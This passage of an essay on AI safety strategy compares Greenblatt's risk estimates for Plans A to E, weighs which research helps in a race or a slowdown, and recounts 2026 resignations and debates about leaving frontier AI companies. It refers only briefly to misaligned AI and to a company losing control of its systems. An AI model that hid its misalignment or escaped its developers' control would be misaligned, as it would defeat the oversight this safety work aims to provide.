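| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company has little support | Very little | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Almost none | 15% | 75% |

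The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a detailed proposal for the situation in the first row.

The average risk over all five rows is 38%, and Plans D and E contribute about 32 of those 38 points. Research that cut the risk under Plan D by ten points would lower the average by 4.5 points, compared with only half a point for the same cut under Plan A. Greenblatt concluded that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, where company staff and managers matter most. Under Plan E, the priority is to create political will.

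These estimates also suggest that early gains in political will are the most valuable. Moving from Plan D to Plan C lowers the risk by 25 points, while moving from Plan C to Plan A lowers it by 13. Persuading a leading company's managers to use its lead for safety could thus do more good than turning that company's restraint into a treaty, and it may also be easier. However, Greenblatt's figures are personal judgements, and a small change in them could alter the order.

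Charbel Raphael objected that the United States could not spend one to three years on safety under Plan B if China was close behind. Greenblatt's brief reply mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies but did not address how well that would work or how China would respond. Doubling the risk under Plan B would add only 1.3 points to the average risk, because Plan B is unlikely. But the objection applies to Plan C too, and a company with a lead of a few months has fewer ways than a government to hold back a foreign rival.

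### Which research helps in which situation?

Alexander divides useful work into work that helps achieve a global pause and work that helps people survive a race. Public awareness, better-informed politicians and verification technology would help achieve a pause. In a race, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible and to have good alignment teams. He wants them to use their lead for alignment work at the last moment, so that they can study AI on the brink of superintelligence. He writes that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a pause was unlikely and prepared for a race.

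The table applies a similar division to four kinds of research.

| Research | Race with little political will | Careful leader with a lead | Long global slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowering the alignment tax | Very useful, since developers adopt only what suits them | Useful, since it leaves more of the lead for defences | Less useful, since a rule can make everyone pay |
| Detecting misalignment | Useful if managers act on the results | Very useful for deciding when to release a system | Very useful for deciding when to end the slowdown |
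| Verification | Little direct use | Useful for a pause among the leading companies | Essential |
| Long-term theory | Probably too late | Probably too late unless AI speeds it up | Potentially decisive |

Work that lowers the alignment tax is the most disputed. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) describes the debate about aligning systems like today's. Critics say the methods are unlikely to work on superintelligence but help companies release products sooner, and that they prevent the minor disasters that might persuade people to stop AI development. Supporters say the methods could let people safely use AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and that this AI could help with alignment research. A researcher who finds both sides plausible could work on hidden or rare faults, which customers give companies little reason to fix.

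Detecting misalignment helps in all three situations, so it is a good choice for a researcher who doesn't know which to expect. Its main weakness is that a company in a hurry can ignore a warning.

Verification research helps mainly by making a regime possible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that governments want a regime and an independent 50% chance that the tools are ready in time. The chance of a regime is then 5%, and finishing the tools would raise it to 10%, a gain worth about 3.5 points in Gan's model. If there is only a 1% chance that governments want one, finishing the tools is worth a tenth as much. But researchers can't safely wait to see whether the political will appears, because Plan A estimates that the tools will take a year or two to develop.

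Long-term theory needs the most time. If a project requires five more years than a race would leave, only the slowdown in Greenblatt's Plan A is long enough, and that plan has a 5% chance of happening. A project that requires two extra months could finish under Plans A, B or C, which together have a 40% chance. To be an equally good bet, the theory project would have to be eight times as valuable if it succeeded. That is possible if the quicker methods fail on superintelligence, as MIRI expects. But funders who support theory on those grounds also have a strong reason to support the slowdown it needs.

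### Leaving or staying

In the autumn of 2026, several people who agreed that the danger was severe made opposite choices about where to work. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this kind of AI.

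Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. He stayed at Anthropic. Someone in his position can accept the whole case for alarm and still think the lack of a plan is a reason to keep working on alignment.

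David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from launch to launch left OpenAI too little time for care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's reliance on trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it is still strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, better methods will achieve less at such a company than they could, because its staff won't have time to use them properly.

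Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He acknowledged that employees have far more information and resources than the public, but argued that the companies' safety efforts do too little to slow the race and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that a careful company, or the United States, must win the race, and he did not expect enough government regulation in time.

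Bengio also invited researchers to join groups such as LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. This is still a bet on technical research without a regime. Even if LawZero succeeds, other developers will have to adopt its design, or somebody will have to protect people from their systems. Critics also worry that a safer design will arrive too late because matching the leading models costs so much.

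Halberstadt argues the opposite, that worried people should take alignment jobs at the leading companies and keep them. If a worried person turns down the job, he argues, an equally talented engineer who doesn't care about extinction will take it, and the company won't slow down at all. But if replacements are that good, the worried employee's technical contribution is small too, except where concern about extinction changes what they choose to study. Most of the effect of resigning would then come from what the public learns from it. Halberstadt advises people to announce in advance what would make them quit and, if possible, to leave together.

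Resignations can draw out information. Coxon's prompted Hubinger's public estimate and led Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team, to explain his reasons for leaving sooner than he had planned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. It is much less clear that resignations make a regime more likely. The White House Accord came three weeks after Coxon resigned, but nobody has shown that the resignation influenced it.

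Alexander objects to the idea that every worried employee has a duty to quit, whatever their role and whatever rival companies do. He fears that acting on it would ruin the alignment teams people would need if no pause came. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that a plan for the good companies to build dangerous AI first amounts to racing, however thoughtful it sounds. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander said he would prefer a mutual pause by everyone or, failing that, by the companies most concerned about alignment. Buterin's objection applies most directly to staff who make models more capable to lengthen a lead. It applies to alignment researchers mainly if their work brings the next release forward.

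Employees could also press their company to pause capability research. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company do this, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other company follows. Gan's model suggests that such a pause would bring only part of the benefit of a common rule. But it would temporarily put more people on alignment research and test whether rivals would respond.

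Benton chose to work on alignment risks from outside the AI companies, at METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that he is optimistic about building the technical tools for slowing AI down, but that political will and legal protection for companies that cooperate are missing. He doubts that the will can develop while outsiders can't see what the most advanced AI is doing. He warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.
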